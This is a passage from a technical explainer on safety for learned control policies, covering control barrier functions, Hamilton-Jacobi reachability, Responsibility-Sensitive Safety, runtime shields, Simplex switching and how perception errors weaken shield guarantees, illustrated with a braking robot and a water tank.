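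Once an engineer has found h, checking the condition takes little computation. Many systems use the condition in a safety filter that changes the policy's command as little as possible. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) strengthens the condition to allow for errors in the state estimate.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

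Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a suitable function instead of requiring the engineer to guess it. The engineer supplies a function g that measures how far a state is from failure, such as the distance to the box, with negative values after a collision. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) gives a compact formula for the case without disturbances:

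V(s) = the maximum, over all ways of controlling the agent, of the minimum of g along the run that starts in s

The value function V is the smallest clearance during the run if the agent acts as well as possible. For the braking robot, the best control is to brake at once, so V = d − v²/4. At 2 m/s, V is 0.5 metres when the box is 1.5 metres away and −0.2 metres when it is 0.8 metres away. The safe set contains the states where V is zero or more. The method starts with the distance, which did not work as a barrier function on its own, and produces the one that worked, d − v²/4.

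With disturbances, the calculation becomes a game in which the agent maximizes the clearance and the disturbance minimizes it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lets the disturbance respond to each action as the agent takes it. This assumption ensures that the result covers the worst possible gust of wind, even though real gusts do not react to the pilot.

A computer can solve the game backwards in time on a grid of states. At the end of the time horizon, V equals g. One time step earlier, V is the smaller of g in the present state and the highest V that the agent can guarantee at the next time step. Repeating this calculation traces collisions back to earlier states, much as the elimination does, but gives each state a clearance instead of a yes or no. In continuous time, the same rule becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.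 The solution also provides the best action in each state.

The main obstacle is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, as does the number of pieces when a starting set is split. With 100 points per variable, a drone described by ten variables needs 10²⁰ points. Bansal and colleagues report exact results for a ten-variable model of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), but only by splitting the model into smaller parts that a computer could solve separately. Not every system can be split this way, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still gives exponential growth as the reason grid methods are confined to systems with few variables.

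### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the engineer supplies | How it scales | How conservative it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | A finite model with every possible next state | The number of states multiplies with each new variable | Exact for the finite model |
| Control barrier function | h, α and a proof that some action always meets the condition | Little computation per decision, but h is hard to find for complex systems | Depends on h and α |
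| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | A dynamics model, limits on disturbances and a measure of distance from failure | The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables | Finds the largest safe set, apart from grid error |

Elimination suits naturally finite problems, such as traffic lights, and rules that involve memory, such as the three-second limit on the valve. For a continuous problem, the engineer has to group states into cells and assume the worst about each. If one cell covers every distance from 1.0 to 1.5 metres, the braking robot is not allowed to drive on at 1.4 metres, because 1.4 and 1.0 metres are the same state in the model.

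Könighofer and colleagues note that finding the largest safe set is undecidable for continuous systems in general, so researchers either restrict themselves to simpler dynamics or accept a smaller set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is usually the best choice for a vehicle with three or four state variables. A barrier function is more realistic for a walking robot with dozens, though it may forbid some safe actions.

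### Learned safe sets

Many researchers now replace the grid with a neural network that estimates V from the state. This makes larger systems practical, but the network can be wrong. If its estimate is too low, the agent is needlessly cautious, and if it is too high, the agent may treat a state as safe when a collision is already unavoidable. As *ConDR* (2026) points out, these methods recover the exact value function only in the limit as the error in the differential equation vanishes over the whole domain.

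Suppose the network's estimate for the braking robot can be up to 0.3 metres too high. At 2 m/s and 0.8 metres from the box, V is −0.2, but the network might output 0.1 and place the state in the safe set. The engineer can prevent this mistake by subtracting 0.3 from every output, but the robot then has to stay 1.3 metres away instead of 1.0 in states where the network was already accurate.

The remaining guarantee depends on how the engineer knows the size of the error. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) proves a limit on how far the network violates the differential equation anywhere in the region of interest. It uses this limit to derive one set that contains all the dangerous states and another that contains only dangerous states. The guarantee still covers the worst case, but the safe set is smaller.

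Other methods use conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to estimate the error from samples. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats the learned safe set as a candidate and lets the user choose a confidence level and an acceptable share of errors. The method then shrinks the candidate set enough to meet those choices, for example so that, with 99.9% confidence, at most 1% of the states in the corrected set are unsafe. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) applies the same kind of correction to learned barrier functions.

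This is a much weaker guarantee than the original. It applies to states drawn at random, but a robot's policy influences which states it visits. A policy that earns rewards for speed will probably spend much of its time near the edge of the safe set, where a small error in V can misclassify a state. The robot could then encounter the bad 1% far more often than once in a hundred states.

Even when a state is in the safe set, an error can also make the learned policy fail to pick the action that would keep the agent there. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) therefore bounds the difference between the learned value and the safety that the policy actually achieves. It also tests groups of independently trained networks as filters.

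Training can reduce the errors beforehand. *ConDR* trains the network to overestimate the unsafe region. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) search for states that the network wrongly treats as safe and retrain it on them. Their method enlarged the certified regions on every benchmark they tried, and their filter had no safety violations in a simulator or in races with a real vehicle. The race results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the filter is safe.

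### People who may step out

The safe set also depends on what the engineer assumes about people. Suppose the only assumption is that they move no faster than 3 m/s, so a nurse might run towards the robot at that speed at any moment, even while it is braking. If the robot drives on for one more period and then brakes, it takes 1.1 seconds to stop, during which she can cover 3.3 metres. The robot may therefore drive on only if she is at least 4.5 metres away, which ensures that it stops before they meet. Under this rule, it would hardly move in a busy corridor.

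Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is one published answer. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. They argue that a car can never rule out every collision, because on a motorway with traffic on all sides any neighbour could swerve into it. RSS instead aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, given reasonable assumptions about everyone else. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

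d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and ρ is its response time. During that time it may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b or more. The front car moves at v_f and brakes at no more than b_f.

For the braking robot and a stationary box, ρ is 0.1 seconds and both a and v_f are zero, so the formula gives 1.2 metres again. If the robot follows a cart that also moves at 2 m/s and can brake at no more than 4 m/s², the distance falls to 0.7 metres, because the cart also needs room to stop. If the cart brakes harder than that, the robot may hit it. Assuming the cart could stop instantly would remove this risk, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say such caution would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set such braking limits.

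They treat pedestrians the same way, with different numbers. On a residential street, they assume that a person standing still might accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow down at the same rate, covering 50 cm. The braking robot could then keep driving when the person is 1.7 metres away, instead of 4.5. For someone running at 10 km/h, they give a distance of roughly 15 metres, although the formula gives only about 5 with the same parameters.

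At a crossing with a red light for pedestrians, the car may assume that people stay on the pavement. If someone steps out too late for the car to stop, the car could hit them, but it would not be responsible under RSS. A state that RSS counts as safe can therefore still lead to a death. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that the rules for following distance prevent collisions, provided that other cars keep to the assumed limits. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. The safe distance can be derived mathematically from the assumptions, but how much risk people should have to accept from a robot in their corridor is not a mathematical question.

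### When stopping is dangerous

The braking robot's safe set is easy to find because every safe run can end at a standstill, but the definition does not require this. A car that stops on a railway crossing to avoid the car in front may still be hit by a train. The unsafe states must then include standing on the track when a train arrives, and entering the crossing is a safe action only if the car is certain to be able to leave it.

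An aeroplane cannot stop in the air. Bansal and colleagues consider two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. They treat the other pilot's choices as the disturbance and look for states from which the first aircraft can keep its distance whatever the other one does. They also use the Dubins car, a simple vehicle model that moves at a fixed speed and can only steer. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes control barrier functions on an F-16 jet.

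A drone that always flies at 10 m/s and turns with a radius of 20 metres must start turning at least 20 metres before a long wall that it is flying straight towards. If it makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, it travels 1 metre between decisions, so it can safely continue straight only if the wall is at least 21 metres away. Because it cannot stop, it stays safe after turning by continuing to circle. A dead-end canyon 30 metres wide is too narrow for this circle, which is 40 metres across. A drone flying towards the closed end is therefore already outside the safe set, even though it may have several minutes before it hits anything.

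Such agents also need to know in time which actions are safe. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that avoids huge tables by analysing the next few steps while the agent operates. It has no guaranteed limit on computing time, so they consider it suitable only where the agent can halt and wait without causing harm. A drone that cannot hover needs the analysis to finish before its next decision, or a prepared manoeuvre such as circling. Circling is safe only while the battery lasts. If the state includes the battery level, the safe set contains only states from which the drone can still reach a landing site.

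## How a shield enforces safe actions at run time

Knowing which actions are safe protects an agent only if something stops it from taking the others. A shield can do this at run time. Engineers can then verify only the shield, which is much smaller than the policy. Bloem and others proposed shields for systems in general in 2015, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted them to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward.

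For the braking robot at 2 m/s, the shield can be a single comparison. If the box is at least 1.2 metres away, the shield lets "keep going" through; otherwise it sends "brake". The comparison stays the same whenever engineers retrain the policy, even if the policy is a network with millions of weights.

### From a safety rule to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues start with a safety rule in linear temporal logic, a notation that describes sequences of events using operators such as "always" and "at the next step". A program translates the rule into an automaton, which is a finite set of states with instructions for moving between them. The current state records just enough of the past to determine whether the next event breaks the rule.

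The engineer then supplies a coarse dynamics model, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. The model can omit anything irrelevant to the rule. It must allow every event that can happen, but it can also allow events that never happen.

A program combines the automaton and the model into a safety game and solves the game by eliminating states. The shield is the resulting table, which lists, for each remaining state, the actions that are sure to lead to another remaining state.

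### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate these steps with a water tank. The water level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the valve must keep each new position for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to keep the energy used to heat the water low. It isn't given the relationship between energy use and water level, and the shield doesn't need it.

The automaton has to track whether the valve is open or shut and whether it last switched one second ago, two seconds ago or earlier, which gives six combinations. It also sorts the level into three ranges: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. Only the middle range is acceptable.

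The model limits inflow and outflow, so the level can rise by 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and fall by 0 to 1 litre per second while it is shut. Six valve situations at each of a hundred levels, plus one state for failure and one for a tank that departs from the model, would account for the game's 602 states.

These rates set the limit for opening the valve at 93 litres. From there, six more litres bring the level to 99, which is still acceptable, but from 94 litres it could reach 100.

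If the valve shuts when the water is low, it may not be able to reopen before the tank runs dry. The tank can lose 3 litres in three seconds without inflow. A tank holding 4 litres would still have 1 litre left, but one holding 3 litres could be empty, so an open valve must stay open when the level is below 4 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues report the limits of 93 and 4. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table, with levels in whole litres:

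| Valve | Level | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Shut for three seconds or more | 1 | Open |
| Shut for three seconds or more | 2 to 93 | Open or stay shut |
| Shut for three seconds or more | 94 to 99 | Stay shut |
| Open for three seconds or more | 1 to 3 | Stay open |
| Open for three seconds or more | 4 to 97 | Shut or stay open |
| Open for three seconds or more | 98 or 99 | Shut |
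| Switched less than three seconds ago | Any | No change |

The limits depend on the valve's position because switching the valve fixes its position for three seconds, while leaving it alone fixes it for only one. For example, at 95 litres an open valve may stay open for another second, but a shut valve must stay shut.

### Minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues also require minimal interference, meaning the shield blocks an action only if the action could endanger safety. To prove that their shields meet this requirement, they construct, for every blocked action, an environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far. In that environment, the action creates some chance of a violation whatever the agent does afterwards, so a shield that allowed it could not be safe.

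The shield's interference is minimal only relative to its model. Suppose the real tank always loses 1 litre per second. The level could then rise by at most 3 litres in three seconds, and the valve could safely open at up to 96 litres. The shield still forbids opening at 94, because its model allows for the possibility of no outflow. An engineer who wants fewer interventions must supply a more precise model, which makes the game larger and requires more knowledge of the tank.

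The construction also ensures that the shield always has at least one safe action to allow, provided that the run starts in a state from which the agent can win the game and the environment behaves as modeled. Under these conditions, the agent can still win from every state it reaches.

### Before or after the policy

An engineer can place the shield before or after the policy. A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the policy chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. With the braking robot 1.1 metres from the box, a preemptive shield would offer only "brake", while a post-posed shield might receive "keep going" and send "brake" to the motors. In their survey of runtime enforcement, Könighofer and colleagues call the two types pre-shields and post-shields.

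The preemptive shield is simple to combine with learning. Removing unsafe actions from a Markov decision process leaves another Markov decision process, so algorithms that converge on the original kind of problem still converge. The learner does need access to the shield's memory, because the allowed actions can depend on past events. In the tank, for instance, the actions allowed at a given water level can differ depending on when the valve last moved.

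A post-posed shield works even with a finished policy that cannot take a list of safe actions as input. When the policy proposes an unsafe action, the shield replaces it with a safe one that the designer fixed in advance. To give the policy more influence over the choice, Alshiekh and colleagues also let it rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one.

If the agent is still learning, the designer has to decide what reward it receives when the shield replaces its action. A penalty discourages the unsafe action but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids it. If the agent instead receives the reward earned by the substitute, it has no reason to avoid the unsafe action, because proposing either action earns the same reward. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

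### Shields that accept some risk

The safety game allows only actions that are safe in the worst case, so it can rule out nearly every action in a busy place. A probabilistic shield instead uses the likelihood of each outcome and allows actions whose risk is low enough.

Scarbro and colleagues define the risk of an action as the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of further steps, the lookahead, if it behaves as safely as possible after that action. The shield admits the action if this risk is at most λ. They prove that if the agent starts safely and never runs out of permitted actions, then over a run of n steps

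probability of reaching an unsafe state ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The proof uses a lower bound on the probability that the agent is still safe. The bound starts at 1, and each permitted action multiplies it by at least 1 − λ, so after n steps the agent is still safe with probability at least (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For the braking robot, 100 steps take ten seconds. The bound is this high despite the 1% limit per action because the shield checks each action separately, without counting risks already taken. A policy could take a risk of nearly 1% at one step and, if nothing goes wrong, take another at the next.

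The 63% is an upper bound. The actual probability would come close to it only if the policy found an action with almost the maximum permitted risk at nearly every step, and a robot in an empty corridor has no such action. The actual probability may be far lower, but the theorem does not show by how much. Lowering the bound to 1% over 100 steps would require a λ of about 0.0001, and in a busy place the shield might then permit very few actions. The experiments by Scarbro and colleagues don't show how loose the bound is in practice, because they concern agents with imperfect perception, to which this theorem does not apply.

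### When no action is left

The theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a stuck state, in which the shield permits no action. Such states can occur even with perfect perception, because a shield with limited lookahead may not detect a danger until it is too late to avoid it.

Suppose the braking robot's shield checks each action followed by the best possible behaviour over the next five steps, or half a second. At 2 m/s and 1.1 metres from the box, the shield permits "keep going", because the robot would then be at 0.9 metres and could not hit the box within half a second if it braked. At 0.9 metres the shield permits only braking. One step later the robot is 0.71 metres away and still moving at 1.8 m/s. Both actions now lead to a collision within the lookahead, so the shield permits neither. The collision became unavoidable when the robot kept going at 1.1 metres, which the shield had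 permitted.

A ten-step lookahead would have prevented this, since the robot needs one second to stop from 2 m/s. Yet the formula for the bound does not include the lookahead length, because that length affects whether the agent gets stuck, and the theorem assumes that the agent does not.

Scarbro and colleagues suggest that an agent in a stuck state could stop operating autonomously or hand control to a person. Before deploying the system, designers can also analyse how often stuck states occur and change λ or the lookahead. Handing over control would not help the robot at 0.71 metres, because it will hit the box in about 0.6 seconds even with the brakes fully on.

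Another way to avoid stuck states is to compare each action with the safest one available. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that admits an action if its risk, multiplied by a factor δ between 0 and 1, is no greater than the risk of the safest action. The safest action always meets this condition, so the agent always has at least one action. With δ = 0.5, the shield admits actions with up to twice the lowest available risk, which is 4% when the safest action has a risk of 2%, but 80% when the safest action has a risk of 40%.

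Scarbro and colleagues object that such a relative limit gives no guarantee for the whole run, because even the safest action may be very dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues also describe a compromise that uses a fixed limit λ and takes the safest action when no action meets it. This seems the most sensible choice for a robot that must act at every step. However, the bound no longer holds once the robot takes an action with a risk above λ.

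### Effects on safety and reward

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings. In one, a car learned to drive clockwise round a block without hitting the walls. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

In the computer game Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shielded agent never broke the rules about surfacing and scored about the same as it did without the shield. In the water tank task, learners with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much faster.

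The researchers also tried a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield, with a robot that had to visit several places on a grid. The shielded robot and an unshielded robot without the large penalty both reached the highest reward, but the robot with the large penalty did not.

Könighofer and colleagues tested a shield in a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all its apples first without running into the other. An agent that learned and played with a shield won 96 of 100 games, and one without a shield won 54. The difference is large, but the learner's only information was the distance to the next apple, so it had little chance of learning to avoid the other snake on its own.

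A second group of agents used neural networks that received the map and the positions of both snakes. They earned rewards that encouraged them to cut off the other snake, which meant getting dangerously close to it. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
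| Shield, λ = 0.01, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Shield, λ = 0.5, with a penalty for each blocked action | 741 | 925 |

With the shield, all four agents did about equally well and none lost by colliding. Without it, the agents trained with a shield did clearly worse than the one trained without. They had never experienced the collisions that the shield prevented, so they had not learned to avoid them. Penalties for blocked actions helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues think this may be because the shield blocks an action several moves before the collision it could lead to, which makes the reason for the penalty hard to learn.

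A robot trained with a shield should therefore keep using it after training. If the shield fails, the robot is likely to be more dangerous than one that learned caution by itself.

A strict shield can also reduce performance. In another test, agents with λ = 0.01 earned slightly less during training than agents with λ = 0.5. The strict shield kept them away from apples whenever there was a small risk of a collision, so the other snake could finish first. All these results come from games and simulations, where the designers had a good model of the dynamics.

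### The nearest safe command

A list of permitted actions works for a valve with two settings, but a drone can choose from infinitely many velocities. A safety filter therefore usually looks for the permitted command nearest to the policy's, by solving this problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² over all commands u that satisfy dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here u_policy is the policy's command, and the condition is the one that defines a control barrier function h. For most vehicle models, dh/dt depends linearly on the command, so the problem is to minimise a squared distance subject to linear limits, which is a quadratic program. Standard software can solve small quadratic programs fast enough to run at every decision.

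With α(h) = h, the braking robot must decelerate at 1 m/s² or more when it is 2.0 metres from the box, as calculated earlier. If the policy outputs 0.4 m/s², the filter raises the command to 1 m/s², but it leaves a command of 1.5 m/s² unchanged.

With two directions of movement, the filter can also steer. Suppose a drone follows velocity commands exactly, so h can be its distance to an obstacle. The obstacle is half a metre away, ahead and to the left, and with α(h) = h the drone may approach it at no more than 0.5 m/s. The direction to the obstacle is 0.8 forward and 0.6 left. The policy commands 1 m/s straight ahead, which would bring the drone closer at 0.8 m/s, or 0.3 m/s too fast. The nearest permitted command removes this excess, leaving 0.76 m/s forward and 0.18 m/s to the right, so the drone slows a little and moves aside. Slowing down without changing direction would require reducing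 the speed to 0.625 m/s, a larger change to the command.

The nearest command is not always the most useful one, because the filter minimises the change at the present moment and ignores the drone's destination. If the obstacle were straight ahead, the filter would only slow the drone more and more as it approached, and would never steer it round the side.

The quadratic program can also have no solution, which is the continuous version of a stuck state. If h is designed for stronger brakes than the robot has, the robot may be unable to carry out any command that satisfies the condition. The proof that some command always satisfies the condition must therefore use the real limits of the motors and brakes.

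### Switching to a trusted controller

An older approach, the Simplex architecture, switches between two controllers, so it needs neither a list of safe actions nor a nearest safe command. One is an advanced controller, which may be a learned policy, and the other is a simpler base controller that engineers have verified. The engineers also work out a region of states in which the base controller is sure to keep the system safe. The advanced controller operates as long as the system's next state is inside this region. Otherwise, a switch hands control to the base controller.

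Könighofer and colleagues describe model predictive shielding as a version of this idea that checks the region while the agent operates. Before the agent takes the policy's next action, the shield tests whether a safe backup policy could, within a set number of steps, bring the agent from the resulting state to one where it can remain safe indefinitely. If not, the backup policy takes over.

For the braking robot, a base controller that brakes fully gives the same 1.2-metre limit as the shield, because braking is the only way to avoid the box. If the robot could also steer, Simplex with a base controller that only brakes would still never let it get too close to the box to stop in time, even where steering would avoid the box. A shield computed from the largest safe set would let the robot get that close as long as it could still drive round the box. Könighofer and colleagues point out that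 a shield interferes less because it lets the agent choose any safe action.

But Simplex requires much less analysis, because the engineer only has to verify one simple controller and the region where it works, rather than solve a game over every possible action. This may be the only practical option for a robot with dozens of state variables, though the robot will sometimes stop when it could have driven on.

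### Which rules a shield can enforce

A shield can enforce any safety property if the game has a winning strategy. Alshiekh and colleagues define a safety property as a rule whose every violation shows after a finite time and cannot be undone later. The rule can concern a single state, as in "never touch an obstacle," or a sequence of events, as in "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds."

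By contrast, a robot can't definitely break the rule "the robot eventually reaches the ward" at any particular moment, because however long it has spent in the corridor, it could still reach the ward later. Computer scientists call such rules liveness properties. They matter because a robot could satisfy every rule about collisions by never leaving its charging station.

One solution is to add a deadline. "The robot reaches the ward within ten minutes" is a safety property, because any violation is certain after ten minutes. A shield can then block any action that would make the deadline impossible to meet. But if the model allows someone to stand in a doorway for ten minutes, the agent cannot be sure of meeting the deadline, and no such shield exists.

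In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) developed a shield that enforces progress without a deadline. It covers the omega-regular properties, a large class of rules about endless runs that includes "always", "eventually" and "again and again". The method first analyses which states can follow which, without needing the probabilities. From this it derives three lists: actions the agent must never take, actions it must eventually stop taking, and groups of actions it must keep choosing from if it keeps returning to the states where they are available.

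At run time, the shield adjusts the policy's action probabilities. Suppose a robot has to visit its charger repeatedly, and at a certain junction its policy turns towards the charger with probability 0.2. The shield counts the visits to the junction since the last such turn, multiplies the count by an enforcement parameter γ, adds the result to the turn's weight, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With γ = 0.1, ten visits without a turn raise its weight from 0.2 to 1.2, against 0.8 for driving on, so the probability of turning is 60%. The shield also removes any action whose probability has fallen to a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the turn becomes certain after 70 visits if γ = 0.1, or after seven if γ = 1.

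An operator can change γ while the robot is working, for example when its battery runs low. Anand and colleagues tested this on 383 simulated grids, where a robot trained to collect rewards also had to keep visiting a target region. Raising γ produced more visits and less reward, especially when the target was far from the rewards. When both collected similar rewards, the shielded robot visited the target much more often than one whose policy they had simply made more random.

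They also prove that, under certain conditions on the map, a small enough γ brings the average reward as close as desired to what the policy earned without the shield. However, visits may then become very rare. If the battery lasts eight hours, the engineer needs to set a deadline for visits, because a guarantee that they will happen eventually is too weak.

### Where the proof burden went

With a shield, engineers no longer have to verify the policy, but they must justify everything the shield relies on. Much of this work would be necessary even without a shield, since a proof about the whole closed loop also needs a model and limits on delay. What engineers must justify falls into four parts.

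Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model, which they argue is unavoidable. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening it at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes adaptive shields by Pranger and others, which estimate probabilities during operation, update the model and periodically compute a new shield. This helps with gradual changes, but the old shield stays in force until there is enough data to correct it. The survey by Könighofer and colleagues describes a method by Fulton and Platzer that also monitors whether the environment still behaves as the proof assumed. If it does not, the learner may take actions outside the proven strategy, and the method guides it back towards states that the model covers. This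 guidance makes unsafe behaviour less likely but no longer rules it out.

The shield must finish its check before the agent acts. Every extra 0.1 seconds it takes adds 0.2 metres to the braking robot's 1.2-metre limit. Looking up an action in a finished table can be fast, but the table may take a long time to compute. Könighofer and colleagues cite a shield for a setting similar to their Snake game that took about six hours to compute for a lookahead of ten steps. Their own method analyses situations as they come up. Every analysis they timed took less than a second for lookaheads of up to 17 steps, but the average was over ten seconds near 30 steps.

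The fallback action that a shield substitutes has to work when the robot needs it, and braking may fail on a freshly mopped floor. The fallback is also safe only with respect to the written rule. If the rule covers only obstacles ahead, the shield will brake even when a loaded cart is close behind.

In the Seaquest experiment, the agent played from images of the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A robot in a hospital corridor has no simulator, so its shield has to get the distance to the box from sensors and a perception function. If the estimate is 1.3 metres when the box is 0.9 metres away, the shield will let the robot keep going.

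## What a shield assumes about perception

A proof that a shield is safe contains an assumption about perception, even where nobody states it. Alshiekh and colleagues write the shield's input as f(s). Here s is the true state, and f reduces it to the facts that the safety rule mentions, such as the water level in a tank. Their correctness theorem concerns the sequence

(f(s(0)), a(0)), (f(s(1)), a(1)), (f(s(2)), a(2)), …

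and guarantees that it obeys the rule. If the tank has an accurate gauge, the shield really does receive f(s). A robot with a camera gives its shield the output of a neural network instead, and the theorem does not cover what happens when that output differs from f(s).

A wrong reading can even disable the shield, because the shield treats any event outside its model as a win for the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such outcomes into a single "paradise state". The shield permits every action that leads to a winning state, so once it reaches this one it permits everything. Suppose the model allows a rise of at most 2 litres per second, but a faulty gauge jumps from 50 to 60 litres within a second. Even though nothing is wrong with the water level, a shield built exactly this way would let the learner open or shut the valve at will from then on. An engineer would probably prefer an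 alarm, but has to add it separately.

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) explicitly assume that their object detector places every object that matters for safety within a distance ε of its true position. The learner chooses actions directly from images, while the detector is a separate network. Before each action, a formally verified check compares the action with the detected positions. If the action is unsafe, the system picks a safe one at random. They prove that the detected positions always satisfy the safety rule. The result applies to the real positions only if the assumption about the detector holds and the rule leaves enough room for errors of size ε.

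The proof by Hunt and colleagues also needs the detected positions to move from image to image as the dynamics model predicts. They call their assumptions "mild and reasonable", but at least this one is stronger than it looks. For the braking robot at 2 m/s, the distance to the box must fall by 0.2 metres per decision. If the detector can be wrong by 0.1 metres either way, the detected distance may fall by anything from 0 to 0.4 metres. The detections can then break the proof's condition even though every error is within the bound, unless the engineer widens the dynamics model to allow for these errors.

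In four simulated tasks, agents with this check took no unsafe actions during training. Agents using the same learning algorithm without the check took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions, depending on the task. The scenes were visually simple, and the researchers trained the detector on a single picture of each object, pasted onto a background. The results show that the method works when detection is nearly perfect, but detection would be much less reliable in a hospital corridor.

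### Exact, bounded or probable

Published shields make the assumption in three strengths:

| Assumption | What it requires of the braking robot | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact state | The estimated distance always equals the true one | Any error |
| Error within a bound | The estimate is always within, say, 0.3 metres, and the network never misses the box | One larger error or one missed box |
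| Correct with a stated probability | The estimate is within 0.3 metres in, say, 99% of images | Images unlike those that gave the 99% |

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues needs the exact state, and the method of Hunt and colleagues needs a bound on perception errors. Scarbro and colleagues use a perception function that returns a set of state estimates containing the true state with at least a chosen probability, called the coverage. A weaker assumption is easier to satisfy but gives a weaker guarantee. If errors stay within a bound, the shield can be safe in every run, whereas a probability can only limit how often the shield fails.

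A figure such as 99% also depends on which images the engineer counts. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) separates two ways such a figure can stop being true. One is control-based shift, in which a new policy takes the agent to different states. Suppose the robot's network misjudges the distance in 0.2% of images taken more than 3 metres from a box and in 5% of those taken closer. If 90% of the test images are distant, the overall error rate is about 0.7%. A robot that spends half its time near boxes has an error rate of 2.6%, even though the network and lighting are the same.

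Counting the errors separately for each state removes this problem, because a new policy changes how often the robot is near a box but not how often the network errs there. It does not remove deployment shift, where the error rates themselves change, for example because the corridor is darker than in the test images. Scarbro and Mangal replace each error rate with an interval to allow for some of this shift. But they calculate the interval from the number of labelled images, so it accounts for sampling error, and a change in lighting could still push the true rate far outside it.

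### A collision that the shield permits

The braking robot is moving at 2 m/s and is 1.0 metre from the box. Only braking is safe. The network, however, estimates the distance at 1.3 metres, which is above the shield's limit of 1.2, so the shield permits "keep going". After 0.1 seconds the robot is 0.8 metres away. If the error persists, the estimate is now 1.1 metres and the shield brakes fully. The speed v at which the robot reaches the box follows from

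v² = 2² − 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8

so the robot hits the box at about 0.9 m/s.

The shield's own records look correct. It let the robot keep driving at 1.3 metres and braked at 1.1 metres, as its table requires. According to its figures, the robot would stop 0.1 metres short of the box.

Smaller errors do more damage than their size suggests, because the worst-case impact speed grows with the square root of the error. If the estimate is always e metres too long, the shield may permit one last period of driving at a true distance of 1.2 − e metres. That leaves 1.0 − e metres for braking, and the robot hits the box at 2√e metres per second. This speed is 0.2 m/s for an error of 1 centimetre, 0.6 m/s for 10 centimetres and 1.1 m/s for 30 centimetres. The last figure is slightly higher than in the example, where the robot got its last permission a little further from the box. An estimate that is too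 short makes the robot brake early, which is harmless if nothing is behind it.

The collision is worse if the detector misses the box altogether. Hunt and colleagues check their safety rule against each hazard on the detector's list, and the detector lists an object only if it assigns the object a probability of at least 50%. If the box is the only hazard and scores 49%, the list is empty, and an empty list satisfies any rule of the form "stay away from every hazard". The shield then permits every action, and the robot hits the box at 2 m/s, with about five times the energy of the collision at 0.9 m/s.

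The braking distance limits how many times in a row the robot can fail to detect the box and still stop in time. If its first chance to detect the box is at 3.0 metres, it can miss it in ten images in a row, detect it at 1.0 metre and still stop. After an eleventh miss, it starts braking at 0.8 metres and hits the box at 0.9 m/s again.

### Two states that look the same

Better training can reduce such errors, but some limits don't depend on the network. Let Safe(s) be the set of safe actions in state s. Suppose two states, s₁ and s₂, can produce the same observation, and Safe(s₁) and Safe(s₂) have no action in common.

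A shield that uses only the current observation cannot be safe in both states, because it receives the same input in both and must therefore permit the same actions. Any action it permits is missing from Safe(s₁) or from Safe(s₂), so it is unsafe in at least one of the states. If the shield permits no action, a moving machine still does something, even if it only rolls on, and that is also unsafe in one of the two states.

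The argument also holds if the shield chooses actions at random. No action is safe in both states, so the probability of picking an action that is safe in s₁ and the probability of picking one that is safe in s₂ add up to at most 1. In at least one of the states, the shield therefore picks an unsafe action at least half the time.

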